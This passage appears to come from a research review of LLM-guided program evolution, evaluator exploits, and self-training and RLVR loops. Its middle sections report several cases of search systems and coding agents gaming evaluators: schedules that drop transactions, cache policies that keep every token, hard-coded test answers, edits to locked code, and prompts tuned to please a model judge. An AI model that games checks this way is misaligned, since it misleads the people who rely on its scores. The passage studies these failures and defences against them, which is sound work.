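With GPT-5 mini and equal tokens, evolution beat sampling by 5% or less on 11 of the 15 pairs of task and strategy, and sampling was slightly ahead on one. Evolution won by 23% to 28% on the other three, all on the Heilbronn task. In that task, programs place points inside a triangle to make the smallest triangle formed by any three of them as large as possible.

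Oved and colleagues conclude that the margin used to justify these systems is often an accounting artifact, but their table supports a narrower claim. Switching from counting proposals to counting tokens lowered the average ratio only from 1.09 to 1.07, so evolution's lead was already small on most tasks. The largest correction, from 5.06 to 1.02 on transaction scheduling, came from removing a program that exploited the scorer.

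Six times as many samples made little difference because the best score in a large pool improves slowly as the pool grows. If scores are normally distributed, going from 1,000 samples to 6,000 raises the expected best from 3.24 standard deviations above the mean to 3.72. A search that spends its first 50 proposals on fresh samples starts with an expected best of about 2.25. If it then runs 19 more generations of 50, it needs to gain only about 0.08 standard deviations per generation to catch up with the 6,000 samples. On tasks like PRISM, apparently either the search couldn't gain that much or both methods had already reached the highest possible score.

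A useful lead can also look trivial when expressed as a ratio. On circle packing, the best of 40 runs scored 2.636 with EvoX and 2.623 with OpenEvolve, a difference of 0.5%. A 4% lead over sampling is eight times that difference.

The comparison probably understates what evolution can do with a bigger budget. It ended when the 8,000 independent samples ran out, at 28 to 48 million tokens, which covers only about a fifth of the logged evolution data. By then sampling had almost stopped improving on most tasks, and the last doubling of the number of samples added 0% to 3.6%, depending on the task. Evolution was still improving, so Oved and colleagues describe their margins as lower bounds.

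The benefit of evolution also depends on the model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, evolution again produced a large gain on Heilbronn and a small one on circle packing, which suggested that the benefit depends on the task. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, evolution's lead on Cloudcast rose from roughly zero to more than 50%. Nobody has explained this increase, and none of the three models is a 2026 flagship.

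Tokens are also the wrong unit when evaluation takes most of the compute. If testing one candidate means training a model or running an agent for hours, six times as many samples take nearly six times as much compute, however short their prompts are. It is then fairer to compare searches with equal numbers of evaluations.

### When later attempts build on earlier ones

Two other studies from 2026 reach nearly opposite conclusions about whether a model benefits from editing its earlier work. In *Dictionaries, Not Darwin*, Li (2026) tested models on recovering a formula from data. The main comparison used 25 problems with three runs each, and every method had 100 model calls per run. The errors in the table are on data outside the range used to find the formula.

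| Method | Median error | Runs that solved the problem, of 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh, independent formulas | 0.049 | 16 |
| Editing selected parents | 0.045 | 16 |
| Combining several selected parents | 0.200 | 11 |
| Pooling terms from fresh formulas | 0.000000005 | 50 |

Editing parent formulas was no better than writing new ones from scratch each time. The quality of the new formulas in the first round strongly predicted whether a run would succeed. When one successful and one unsuccessful run were picked at random, the successful run had the better first-round formulas about 96% of the time.

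The last method, PTB-Search, still uses selection, but it selects terms instead of parents. It splits 100 independent formulas into their terms, adds some generic ones, and searches for a combination of up to six that fits the training data. It has to score the terms together because two terms can each predict the data badly alone and still fit it exactly as a pair, for example when the right answer is the small difference between them. From the same pools of terms, methods that scored whole sets solved up to 169 of 717 cases, while methods that ranked terms one at a time solved at most 78.

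It is unclear how much the language model contributed to that success. Generic terms alone solved 35 of the 75 cases. On a second group of 90 cases, which Li held back until the method was final, generic terms solved 24, one more than the combined pool. Much of the improvement over evolution therefore comes from sparse regression, an old statistical technique that suits formulas because, unlike most programs, they can be split into terms.

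Li also ran the comparison on ordinary programs, in this case rules for packing items into as few bins as possible. On easy instances, no form of evolution clearly beat fresh sampling. On harder ones, fresh sampling used 3.91% more bins than the benchmark on average, and editing parents used 3.57% more, a difference that could easily be chance. Keeping an external population and recombining its members used 3.36% more, with seven wins and no losses against fresh sampling. Asking the model to combine two parents did best, at 3.20% with only a quarter of the budget, though the same instruction had made the formulas worse. The hard test had only nine comparisons, after Li dropped some runs because of billing and connection errors.

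Yang and Shi (2026), in *Lineage Is Memory*, found a much larger benefit from inheritance. Across 1,750 runs on nine tasks, they had models improve prompts and short programs, using feedback on the cases that the current version got wrong. One arm edited the best version so far, while the other always edited the starting version, with the same number of evaluations. Over the seven main tasks, editing the best version raised accuracy on unseen cases by an average of 24 percentage points.

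One of their tasks shows why. The prompt has to include 12 category names that appear only in the feedback, and in each round the model sees only the first four errors, which cover two categories. If every attempt starts from the original prompt, the model sees the same two categories each time. But if the search keeps successful edits, the solved cases drop off the list and two new categories take their place. Six successful edits then cover all 12 categories, and the budget allows seven edits.

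Editing the best version with only four errors shown scored 16 points higher than starting over with a summary of every error. Yang and Shi point out that their tasks favour methods that accumulate rules, because most of the starting versions left out rules or names that the model could learn only from feedback.

Inheritance helps only if the generator writes what it has learned into the candidate. On a task with 12 kinds of banking query, editing the best prompt led to 37% accuracy, because early edits changed the formatting and left out the category names. Adding a sentence that told the model to copy facts from the feedback into the prompt raised accuracy to 86%. Starting over each time with the same added sentence led to 32%, because those prompts could include only the four categories that appeared in the first round. On a translation task whose starting prompt already listed all the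 options, the added sentence lowered accuracy by 6 points.

Differences between the tasks help reconcile the two studies. In the category task, each correct name is a separate gain that the next edit can preserve. In the formula task, child formulas only weakly inherited useful terms from their parents, and a formula that fits the training data better may be no closer to the real one. In terms of the Price equation, the formula search would be selection with poor copying, which can continue for many generations without progress.

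In *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs*, Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari (2026) searched for short Python programs that divide a mobile network's capacity between services, and evolution did better than fresh sampling. They scored programs on a scale from 0% for a simple baseline to 100% for a reference controller that can see the true state of the radio channel. On unseen data, fresh sampling reached 16%, evolution from scratch 32%, and evolution from an existing program 51%. The three methods made equally many proposals but used different numbers of tokens, so a larger token budget may explain some of the gap between 16% and 32%. The further rise to 51% comes from a better starting point, not from selection.

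### Which parents are worth keeping

A parent's score matters less to a search than the scores of its descendants. In *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the two in a search for better ways to train language models. Their system, POISE, started from GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, and produced 63 variants. It trained a small model with each variant and scored it on six sets of mathematics problems.

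POISE selected three parents in each round. In 11 of 21 rounds, the top-scoring parent did not have the strongest descendant. In one round the parents scored 47.3, 45.2 and 44.2. The top scorer's best descendant reached 48.4, while a descendant of the lowest scorer reached 52.5, the best result of the whole search. The lowest scorer was worse than unmodified GRPO (47.8), so a rule that kept only improvements would have discarded it.

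The highest-scoring of the three parents had the strongest descendant in 10 of 21 rounds, compared with 7 expected by chance. The 11 rounds in which it didn't are therefore not strong evidence against choosing parents by score. But chance alone would produce 10 or more successes about one time in eight, so the data are consistent with the score predicting a little about descendants or nothing at all.

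Small differences in score are unreliable because two of the six problem sets, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, have only 30 problems each. One extra solution on either raises the overall score by 0.67 points. The analysis is also retrospective, so nobody knows what the top scorers would have produced if POISE had given them all the attempts.

POISE tries to predict which parents will have strong descendants. It trains a statistical model on past lineages, where each parent's value is the average, over its best descendants, of

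γ^depth × tanh((descendant's score − parent's score)/β).

The factor γ, which is below 1, gives less weight to descendants that took more generations to appear, and tanh stops one huge gain from dominating. With γ at 0.9 and β at 5, a grandchild that scores 8 points more than the parent counts for 0.75, and a child that scores 1 point more counts for 0.18. The parent rule uses this predicted value along with current performance, diversity and a place on the Pareto front. A new search has few lineages to learn from, so the prediction is least reliable early on, when discarding the wrong parent can do the most harm.

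When the score covers many separate questions, another option is to keep parents that succeed on different ones, as lexicase selection does. Yoo, Zeng and colleagues (2026) designed such a rule in *Meta-Reflective Evolution Effectively Improves Production AI Systems*. Their system, CoCoEvolve, uses MAP-Elites by default, but they also consider alternatives such as always taking the best program and sampling from the Pareto front. Choosing between these rules requires repeated runs of each, because one lucky run can easily reverse their ranking, as it could on Cloudcast.

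CoCoEvolve also makes the model less dependent on the parent program. The model can look up any earlier program in the search and test an edit before submitting it. On 125 hard questions about payment data, CoCoEvolve reached 93% accuracy, compared with 30% for GEPA, a prompt optimizer that shows the model a sample of the parent's results. The two systems differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to one feature, but a mediocre parent does less damage if the model can also consult better programs.

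A search can also select between whole runs. Xing and colleagues found that single chains of 512 edits often got stuck at a low score on two of their three tasks. They therefore kept ten runs going, giving more model calls to the promising ones and occasionally returning to the others. On Heilbronn with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, one version of this method averaged 0.87, compared with 0.68 for always editing the best program and 0.74 for ShinkaEvolve.

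### When selection pays

Evolution outperformed sampling most on tasks where programs could improve through many small edits, each keeping the gains from earlier ones. Oved and colleagues explain the Heilbronn result this way. On their other tasks with GPT-5 mini, a fresh sample was almost as good as an edited program, so selection could add little.

How often the model proposes a good approach also matters. Xing and colleagues suggest that each of their tasks has one family of programs that can reach a high score. The search can start refining almost at once if the model often proposes programs from that family, but it needs many parallel attempts if the model rarely does, because small edits seldom turn the wrong kind of program into the right kind. This would explain why circle packing tolerated many different splits of the budget, while another of their geometry tasks needed a balance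 between generations and children.

One way to test whether selection helps, using little compute, is to generate a few hundred new programs, then spend the same number of tokens editing the best of them. If the edits soon beat every program in the original pool, selection can help. If they don't, generating more new programs is probably a better use of tokens, although an early test will miss tasks where the gains only come later.

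Starting from a good program can limit the search to similar algorithms. Lange and colleagues gave ShinkaEvolve the best programs that another system had written for ten programming contests. ShinkaEvolve raised the programs' scores by about 2.3% on average, and one program improved from what would have been fifth place to second. But most of the new programs used nearly the same algorithms as the old ones, even on tasks where the top human solutions showed that much better scores were possible.

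## How flaws in an evaluator spread through a search

After Oved and colleagues removed programs that exploited the evaluator, AdaEvolve's score on transaction scheduling fell from 5.06 to 1.02 times that of fresh sampling.

The task was to put a database's transactions in order. A database can run transactions side by side unless they use the same data, in which case one has to wait. The order therefore affects how long the whole batch takes, a length of time known as the makespan. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let the Barbarians In*, used this problem and nine others to test whether program search can improve computer systems. In the version that Oved and colleagues ran, each program ordered three workloads of 100 transactions, and its score was

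1,000,000 / (1 + makespan).

The evaluator checked that a schedule was a proper ordering of the transactions it contained, but not that it contained all 100. A program could therefore leave transactions out and get a shorter makespan.

| Method | Best score in 40 runs | Makespan | Transactions scheduled |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 4,386 | 227 | 300 of 300 |
| OpenEvolve | 4,973 | about 200 | about 255 of 300 |
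| AdaEvolve | 21,277 | 46 | 3 of 300 |

Two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs found programs that scheduled one transaction per workload and skipped the other 99. Counting the scheduled transactions would have caught them, but someone has to think of that check. Cheng and colleagues argue that systems research suits program search partly because such checks are easy. Their example is confirming that a load balancer schedules every task.

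The exploit also distorted the ranking of methods. AdaEvolve averaged 4,766 per run, ahead of EvoX at 4,255 and OpenEvolve at 4,229. If both AdaEvolve runs that used the exploit scored 21,277, its other 38 runs averaged about 3,900, which would put it last.

Oved and colleagues report that researchers usually run a method once and sometimes up to three times. Three runs drawn from these 40 would include at least one of the two exploits only 15% of the time, so most small studies would have missed the flaw, and a few would have reported a spectacular result because of it.

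### The exploit as a parent

When best-of-n picks an exploit, one request gets a bad answer, but a search loop also uses the exploit as a parent for new candidates. Oved and colleagues found that in the worst run on this task, the top 69 distinct programs all used the same exploit, and over a third of all candidates got the exploit's score.

Suppose an archive holds 39 honest programs that score 4,200 and one exploit that scores 21,277. Proportionate selection picks the exploit 11% of the time, compared with 2.5% for a random draw. A rule that draws from the best five programs picks it 20% of the time at first. Once the archive also holds four working copies of the exploit, that rule picks only the exploit and its copies, so an honest program that improves from 4,200 to 4,400 can no longer become a parent.

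The exploit is probably also easier to copy than a good program. A good schedule depends on many lines of code working together, so a careless edit can ruin it, while a program that returns one transaction scores the same after almost any edit to the rest of its code.

Removing exploits after a run doesn't recover the effort spent on them. For their corrected comparison, Oved and colleagues scored each run by its best program that scheduled every transaction. They had to drop three runs because the upper part of the archive contained only the exploit.

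An exploit can also displace a good program the search has already found. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched for ways to reduce the memory a language model needs for long prompts. The model stores intermediate results for every token it has read, and each candidate program chose a small share of the tokens to keep.

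In two of four runs, the winning program had lost a few characters from the line that cut its ranked list of tokens to the allowed length, so it kept every token. Both programs scored 95.6 on a test of long-text reading, almost the same as the model's 95.7 with its full memory. Once the researchers restored the cut, the programs scored 68.2 and 27.0 when keeping 12% of the memory.

A longer run had found a good program by iteration 1073, scoring 90.7, close to the 91.2 of the best method Poudel and colleagues had. At iteration 1264, another program that kept every token scored 95.6 and became the best. The search did not retain the earlier program, though the researchers report it as the run's real result.

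### Earlier cases, and one from prompt search

Such failures are much older than language models. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) trace what may be the first recorded case in programming to GenProg, a genetic algorithm that repaired software. Its evaluator checked whether an output list was sorted, so GenProg produced a program that returned an empty list, which is nearly the same trick as the scheduler exploit.

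Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and colleagues collected many more examples in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020). In one, researchers selected simulated creatures for speed, expecting them to evolve ways of walking. Some instead grew into tall towers that gained speed by falling over.

In February 2025, Sakana AI, the company behind ShinkaEvolve, claimed that its AI CUDA Engineer had made common operations on graphics processors 10 to 100 times as fast. Outside users tested the code and found that some of the speed-ups were false. The company acknowledged that the system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check in some cases, and withdrew the affected claims.

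A search for better prompts can also favour prompts that exploit the evaluator. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a search in which a language-model judge graded a system's explanations. One change to the prompt made the system use vocabulary that the judge rated highly, and the pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system's precision at identifying defects, its actual task, did not improve. If a search accepts a prompt like this, the flaw can affect every later input rather than a single answer. The figures are Wahi's own and come from a production system, not a controlled experiment.

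### Checking every required output

The most direct defence is to list every requirement for a valid output and reject any candidate that fails one. After the cache failures, Poudel and colleagues required programs to return exactly the allowed number of tokens, with no repeats and none out of range. A program that breaks this rule now counts as invalid, however well it scores.

Oved and colleagues checked the top program from each run on all five of their tasks. The figures cover the three methods together.

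| Task | What the scorer accepted | Runs whose top program did this |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | answering only 2% of requests | 22 of 120 |
| Transaction scheduling | leaving out transactions | 3 of 120 |
| Cloudcast | sending none of the required data | 2 of 113 |
| Cloudcast | misreporting the price of its own plan | 2 of 113 |
| Circle packing | nothing invalid | 0 of 120 |
| Heilbronn | nothing invalid | 0 of 120 |

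PRISM had the most exploits, but none affected the published comparison because its logs recorded the share of requests answered and the researchers excluded low values throughout. The evaluators for circle packing and Heilbronn already checked the geometry of each answer.

Circle packing can still be exploited. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026), searches on the same problem produced scores above 10 billion, although legitimate programs reach only about 2.64. Those searches used a different evaluator and coding agents that could read and change files. An upper limit on accepted scores would have caught these exploits at once, but it would miss an exploit that scored 2.63, or one like the cache programs, which scored just below the model with its full memory.

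### Running the winners again

Evaluating a candidate a second time helps filter out lucky scores, but an exploit usually scores just as well again. Oved and colleagues re-evaluated the best scheduler from each run so that a lucky random workload wouldn't decide the result, and the program that skipped 297 transactions still came first. They found the problem by examining the schedules it produced.

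In their later audit, Oved and colleagues reran programs under a new rule that required all the transactions. They went through each run in order and tested a program only if it would beat the best valid one so far. This took about six tests per run, while testing every program would have taken about 200, so it can be practical to audit the winners of a search that is too large to audit in full.

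Only a comparison with the real network exposed the false prices on Cloudcast. The simulator calculated a plan's cost from network prices that the program itself supplied, so running the plan again reproduced the false price. The plan also passed the coverage check because it delivered all its data. One program that supplied false prices had produced EvoX's top score on Cloudcast, and removing it cut EvoX's lead over sampling from 8% to 5%.

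### Hidden tests and model judges

Programs can also pass tests by memorising the answers. To study this, Gabor and colleagues gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems, each in a folder with its tests and the script that ran them. The agents could read and edit all of these files. For each problem, the researchers kept 30% of the tests hidden, up to ten. They compared two ways of finding cheating: running the hidden tests and asking a language model to judge the code.

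A faulty test can encourage exploits as well as reject good programs. On the 145 problems with sound tests, Codex, running GPT-5, hard-coded answers to specific tests on only one problem, and Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, did so on only three. On the other nine problems, where the tests rejected some valid answers or broke the problem's own rules, Codex hard-coded answers on four and Claude Code on three.

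Across all the problems, 14 solutions passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Seven were outright cheats, three were shortcuts that worked only on some inputs, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Another three shortcuts also passed every hidden test.

The judges did better on the sound problems. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no errors on them, and GPT-5's only error was a false alarm. Gabor and colleagues conclude that a model judge detects clear cases very well and that hidden tests add little.

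The evidence that the judges are reliable is thin, though. The two agents whose work they graded had cheated outright on only four of the sound problems. A judge that misses a third of cheats would still catch all four about 20% of the time. People also reviewed mainly the solutions that some automatic method had flagged, so a cheat that no method flagged would not count as a miss. Harder tasks may also be harder to judge. Gabor and colleagues cite tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which a GPT-5 judge missed 16.7% of cheats on longer and more complex tasks.

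Hidden tests may be more useful in a search than this comparison suggests. Some of the cheats they didn't single out had already failed the visible tests, so a rule that requires every visible test to pass would reject them anyway. On the sound problems, no hard-coded solution passed all the hidden tests. Hidden tests also cost less to run than a judge, and persuasive text in a program doesn't affect their results.

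New test inputs and new judges protect against different faults. Wahi points out that new inputs can reveal memorised answers but not a shortcut that works on the same judge every time. The prompt that copied the judge's vocabulary would probably have scored well on new inputs too. Catching it required a separate measure, the system's precision in finding defects.

### Partial credit

A search can build on partial progress only if the score rewards it. Cheng and colleagues recommend a smooth scoring function, and FunSearch's designers similarly preferred scores more informative than pass or fail. But such a score can also make leaving the work incomplete the best strategy.

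Claude Code wrote 30 shortcut solutions for the sound problems in EvilGenie, such as programs that solved small inputs properly and gave a fixed answer for large ones. A rule that requires every visible test to pass would reject 24 of the 30. If the search instead scored programs by the share of tests passed, many of those 24 could be selected as parents. That would help if the solution for small inputs could be extended into a general one, but it would hurt if the search kept adding special cases.

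For the scheduler, a penalty can reward progress without making omissions worthwhile. If the evaluator adds one unit of time to the makespan for each missing transaction, the exploit's makespan rises from 46 to 343 and its score falls to 2,907, below the best full schedule's 4,386. However, leaving out a transaction would still improve the score if including it lengthened the schedule by more than one unit.

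A safe penalty for a missing transaction is larger than the longest transaction's running time, because a program can always run the missing transaction after the others finish, which adds at most its own running time. Completing a schedule would then always raise its score, and a schedule with 99 transactions would usually beat one with 50. Few tasks have such a bound. For an essay or a proof, nobody knows how large the penalty for a missing step should be.

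### Limiting what a candidate can change

Cheng and colleagues advise restricting edits because evaluators are easier to protect if candidates can't change them. The software has to enforce this restriction. In the long cache search, comments in the program marked the only part that the language model was supposed to change. Poudel and colleagues later found that OpenEvolve's default prompt didn't mention these markers and that the code that applied edits didn't enforce them. The exploit at iteration 1264 came from a change to a function that was supposed to be locked.

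They recommend putting the limit in both the prompt and the code that applies edits. A limit on the size of each edit is weaker because, as Wahi notes, one edit can replace a large block of text, and many small edits can add up to a large change.

Limiting what candidates could edit would not have stopped the scheduler exploit, because the program returned a short list through the permitted output and the evaluator accepted it. Locking the evaluator prevents a candidate from changing the rules but does not fix any gaps in them.

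### Keeping flagged candidates out of the parent pool

If a check runs during the search, the selection rule can exclude exploits as parents. According to Cheng and colleagues, ShinkaEvolve uses only correct programs for further evolution, while OpenEvolve does not have this requirement. Even a strict requirement depends on what the evaluator accepts as correct, so the three-transaction schedule would have met it.

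In Vesper, a system built by Ishibashi and colleagues, a second coding agent reads each new program after it is scored. If the agent decides that the program exploits the evaluator, the program can't become a parent. They tested this on circle packing with two models, with and without letting the agents read a database of earlier attempts. Each result is the best valid score from two runs.

| Model | Access to earlier attempts | Programs flagged | Best score with reviewer | Best score without reviewer |
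|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-codex | no | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-codex | yes | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-codex-mini | no | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |
| GPT-5.1-codex-mini | yes | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |

Ishibashi and colleagues discarded every score above 3 at the end of the runs without a reviewer. They write that adding a reviewer helped the larger model, but the reviewer never raised the best valid score. It also used tokens that could have been used to generate more programs. With the larger model, searches with a reviewer produced about a quarter fewer programs.

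These results also suggest that an exploit doesn't always ruin a search. The larger model reached a valid score of 2.63599 even in runs where some programs scored over 10 billion and remained eligible as parents. The valid program may have appeared before the exploits spread. Vesper also splits its population into islands and takes 30% of its parents from the lower-scoring programs, which would keep some valid programs in use as parents. Two runs per condition are too few to show which of these mattered.

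Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models exploit evaluators more often, but they compared only two models. The smaller one, GPT-5.1-codex-mini, was also the only reviewer, so it might have overlooked tricks in its own programs. However, it produced no impossible scores in the runs without a reviewer, which supports the view that it made fewer exploits, or at least fewer crude ones.

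It still makes sense to bar flagged programs when exploits are common and one would otherwise take over. Running a resource-intensive reviewer on every program seems less worthwhile when simple checks already reject most exploits. A compromise is to review a program only when it is about to become a parent.

### Selection for whatever the filter misses

A filter that catches 95% of exploits can still let one through if a search tests it many times. When GPT-5.2-codex had access to earlier attempts, Vesper's reviewer flagged an average of 92 programs per run. If a search produces 92 exploits and each has an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is 99%. One may be enough, because its descendants can inherit whatever hid it from the filter.

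The filter also changes which exploits are left. Suppose 90% of exploits are crude and the filter catches 99% of them, while the other 10% are subtle and it catches half. After filtering, about 85% of the surviving exploits are subtle. These survivors become parents for the next round, so the filter catches a smaller share of new exploits even though it hasn't changed. Goodhart's law therefore applies to the filter as well as the score.

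Lehman, Clune and colleagues' collection includes an experiment by Charles Ofria that shows the same process without a language model. Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds went up anyway, because the organisms had evolved to recognise the test environment and stop copying themselves there.

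One remedy is to keep at least one check out of the search. If hidden tests help choose parents, they become part of the score, and candidates can adapt to them as they did to the visible tests. Wahi describes a system that keeps some cases frozen and restricts what the components proposing changes can see of them. It also includes impossible cases, whose official answers are deliberately wrong. A program that gives one of these answers has probably found the answer key, so a pass triggers an investigation and doesn't count towards the score.

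A check that isn't used during the search can still become a selection criterion if people rerun the search until the winner passes. Suppose every run ends in an exploit, and the final check has an independent 5% chance of missing each one. The chance that at least one exploit passes within ten runs is about 40%.

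## Training a model on its own selected outputs

Most of the searches described so far changed an archive and left the language model as it was. When a model trains on its own selected outputs, selection changes the generator. The model produces many outputs, a filter or score picks some of them, and training makes outputs like those more likely. The next round samples from the new model. If an exploit gets past the filter, the model becomes more likely to produce it, and nobody can delete it from the weights as they could from an archive.

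The loop has had several names. STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner, 2022) had a model write explanations, kept those that ended in the correct answer, and trained the model on them. ReST (2023) kept outputs that a reward model scored above a threshold, and raised the threshold each round. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is the general name for training on outputs that pass a filter.

### How each round shifts the proportions

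Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analysed a version of this loop that runs partly through the public. Image generators such as Midjourney show a user four pictures, the user picks one to enlarge, and the enlarged pictures end up in datasets that can train later models. Ferbach and colleagues treat the choice as Boltzmann selection among K outputs with a temperature of 1. If r(x) is the score of output x and p(x) its probability under the model, the winner is x with probability

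p(x) × average of [K e^r(x) / (e^r(x) + sum of e^r for the other K − 1 outputs)].

For large K, the sum divided by K approaches the average of e^r over all the model's outputs. If training reproduces the distribution of winners exactly, the update is

new p(x) = p(x) × e^r(x) / (average of e^r).

Each output's probability is multiplied by a factor that rises with its score, and dividing the results by their sum keeps the total at 100%. Suppose a model produces three kinds of output, with factors of 1, 1.5 and 2.

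| Rounds | Common kind, factor 1 | Middle kind, factor 1.5 | Rare kind, factor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 5 | 47% | 36% | 17% |
| 10 | 5.5% | 32% | 63% |
| 20 | 0.01% | 2.8% | 97% |

The middle kind's share rises to 41% after seven rounds and then declines, although its factor never changes. A kind's share grows only while its factor is above the average, and the average keeps rising.

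Ferbach and colleagues prove that if the scores have an upper limit and training uses only selected outputs, the average of e^r approaches the highest value the original model could reach, and its variance falls to zero. The variance can rise for several rounds before it falls. In the example, the variance of the factor rises from 0.03 to about 0.15 in the sixth round, because rare kinds are becoming common, and drops to 0.007 by the twentieth.

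Repeated rounds of mild selection also add up to strong selection. Ten rounds multiply the original probabilities by e^(10r), the same as one round of Boltzmann selection at a tenth of the temperature.

The calculation assumes unlimited samples. With 50 samples in the first round, the rare kind would be missing about 60% of the time, and selection couldn't then favour it.

### Mixing in real data

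In their main experiment, Ferbach and colleagues trained an image generator on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In each of ten rounds they generated 50,000 images and kept 2,500. When they scored images by a classifier's probability that the image showed an aeroplane, the generator ended up producing almost nothing but aeroplanes. They then scored images by the classifier's confidence in its predicted class. This score wasn't meant to favour any class, but the classes' shares of the output became increasingly unequal, presumably because the classifier's confidence was higher for some classes than others.

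Adding real photographs to each round's training data kept the classes roughly equal, while the average score rose and then levelled off. The drawback, as the three-kind example shows, is that original data limits how much selection can change the mixture. The rare kind, which would otherwise take over, settles at about 5% if half of each round's data comes from the original mixture, and at 78% if a tenth does.

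Ferbach and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the anchored process can drift. If λ is the ratio of selected to real data, the KL divergence from the starting distribution never exceeds

−ln(1 − λ(K − 1)).

This guarantee requires selected outputs to make up less than 1/K of the data, where K is the number of candidates users choose among. With four pictures to choose from, the limit is a quarter. Selected outputs made up a third of the data in the experiment, which the guarantee covers only when K is 2. Keeping 2,500 images out of 50,000 suggests a much larger K, so the anchor seems to work well beyond the conditions the theorem covers.

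### When the selectors disagree

The people who pick the outputs may not share one set of preferences. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, let a fraction φ of the users choose by a different score, for example because a rival company pays them to spoil the training data. If g is the factor from honest users and h the factor from malicious ones, their update implies that for large K the average of g changes each round by

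(1 − φ) × Var(g)/E(g) + φ × Cov(g, h)/E(h).

If g and h have a positive covariance, the model still improves by the honest users' standard. If the covariance is negative, Wei and Zhang can no longer guarantee improvement, and they show that adding real data doesn't restore the guarantee.

The honest average can still rise when the covariance is negative. Suppose the malicious users reverse the three factors in the example to 2, 1.5 and 1. The covariance is then always negative, but the honest average rises to its maximum of 2 if malicious users make fewer than a third of the choices. If they make 40%, it stops rising at 1.8.

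Disagreement between preferences can also preserve variety. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) study a loop that picks one of two conflicting preferences at random for each selection, using the first with probability q. Under their conditions, nearly all the probability ends up on outputs that are close to the best under one preference or the other, and the share on the first preference's favourites stays near q. The size of the gap depends on how much weight each preference gives to the other's favourites. If that is at most a tenth of the weight it gives its own and q is one half, the long-run share stays between 44% and 56%. If each preference gives the other's favourites half the weight it gives its own, the bounds no longer rule out collapse.

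These results hold without real data, but they assume that every other kind of output becomes less common, which rules out good compromises. Suppose each specialised output gets a factor of 1 from the preference it suits and 0.1 from the other, while a compromise gets 0.7 from both. The compromise averages 0.7 and the specialised outputs 0.55, so the compromise would spread until it displaced them. Alternating preferences therefore preserves variety only when no output satisfies both fairly well.

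### How average success can rise while coverage falls

RLVR updates the model's weights based on the reward for each output, rather than selecting outputs for the model to copy. Many of the studies below use GRPO, in which the model attempts each problem several times, often 8 or 16. The update for each attempt depends on its reward minus the group's average. If one attempt in eight succeeds, training pushes the probability of that attempt up strongly and the probability of each failure down slightly. If all eight succeed or all fail, their rewards produce no update.

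Averages can hide how this training affects individual problems. In the next table, pass@100 is the chance that at least one of 100 samples is correct.

| | Success on problem A | Success on problem B | Mean success | Mean pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 2% | 26% | 93% |
| After training | 90% | 0.2% | 45% | 59% |

The trained model does much better with one sample, but the untrained model does better with four. A group of eight attempts at problem B contains no success 85% of the time, and most training updates come from problems like A. Because all problems share the same weights, those updates can make B's rare solution even rarer.

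*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern across mathematics, programming and questions about images. It compared RLVR-trained models with their base models, mostly Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models were better at small k, but the base models caught up and passed them as k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9 points at k = 128.

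Yue and colleagues checked whether lucky guesses could explain this by reading the solutions to problems that the models rarely got right. On the hardest GSM8K problems that each model could solve, the base model had a valid chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 and the trained model for 23 of 25. They also found that the base models could already produce the kinds of solutions that the trained models gave. They concluded that current RLVR makes existing solutions easier to sample but adds no fundamentally new reasoning. Training on a stronger model's outputs, by contrast, extended the range of problems a model could solve.

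### Whether RLVR adds new abilities

The strictest form of the claim is that RLVR can't produce any text to which the base model gives zero probability. This hardly limits a language model, because its softmax gives every possible text some probability. Yue and colleagues accept that sampling random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution, and base their argument on practical numbers of samples.

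When only a practical number of solutions is sampled, better use of old skills can look the same as a new ability. Suppose a solution needs ten steps and the model gets each right 10% of the time. Its chance of getting the whole solution right is one in 10 billion. If training raises each step to 90%, the whole solution succeeds 35% of the time, even though the model could already do each step some of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues similarly that RLVR improves solvable subtasks and combines them into reasoning that was absent from the base model.

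Other replies report that trained models solved problems the base model handled badly. ProRL, which trained models for much longer than usual, reported such gains. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), they appeared on some difficult coding and unfamiliar tasks, while progress stalled on others. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), training in stages brought a model to a 100% pass rate on Manufactoria-HAS, a family of problems used as a clean test. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) suggests why duration could matter. Early training reinforces choices that already succeed often, and rarer but better choices may gain only after those have stabilised.

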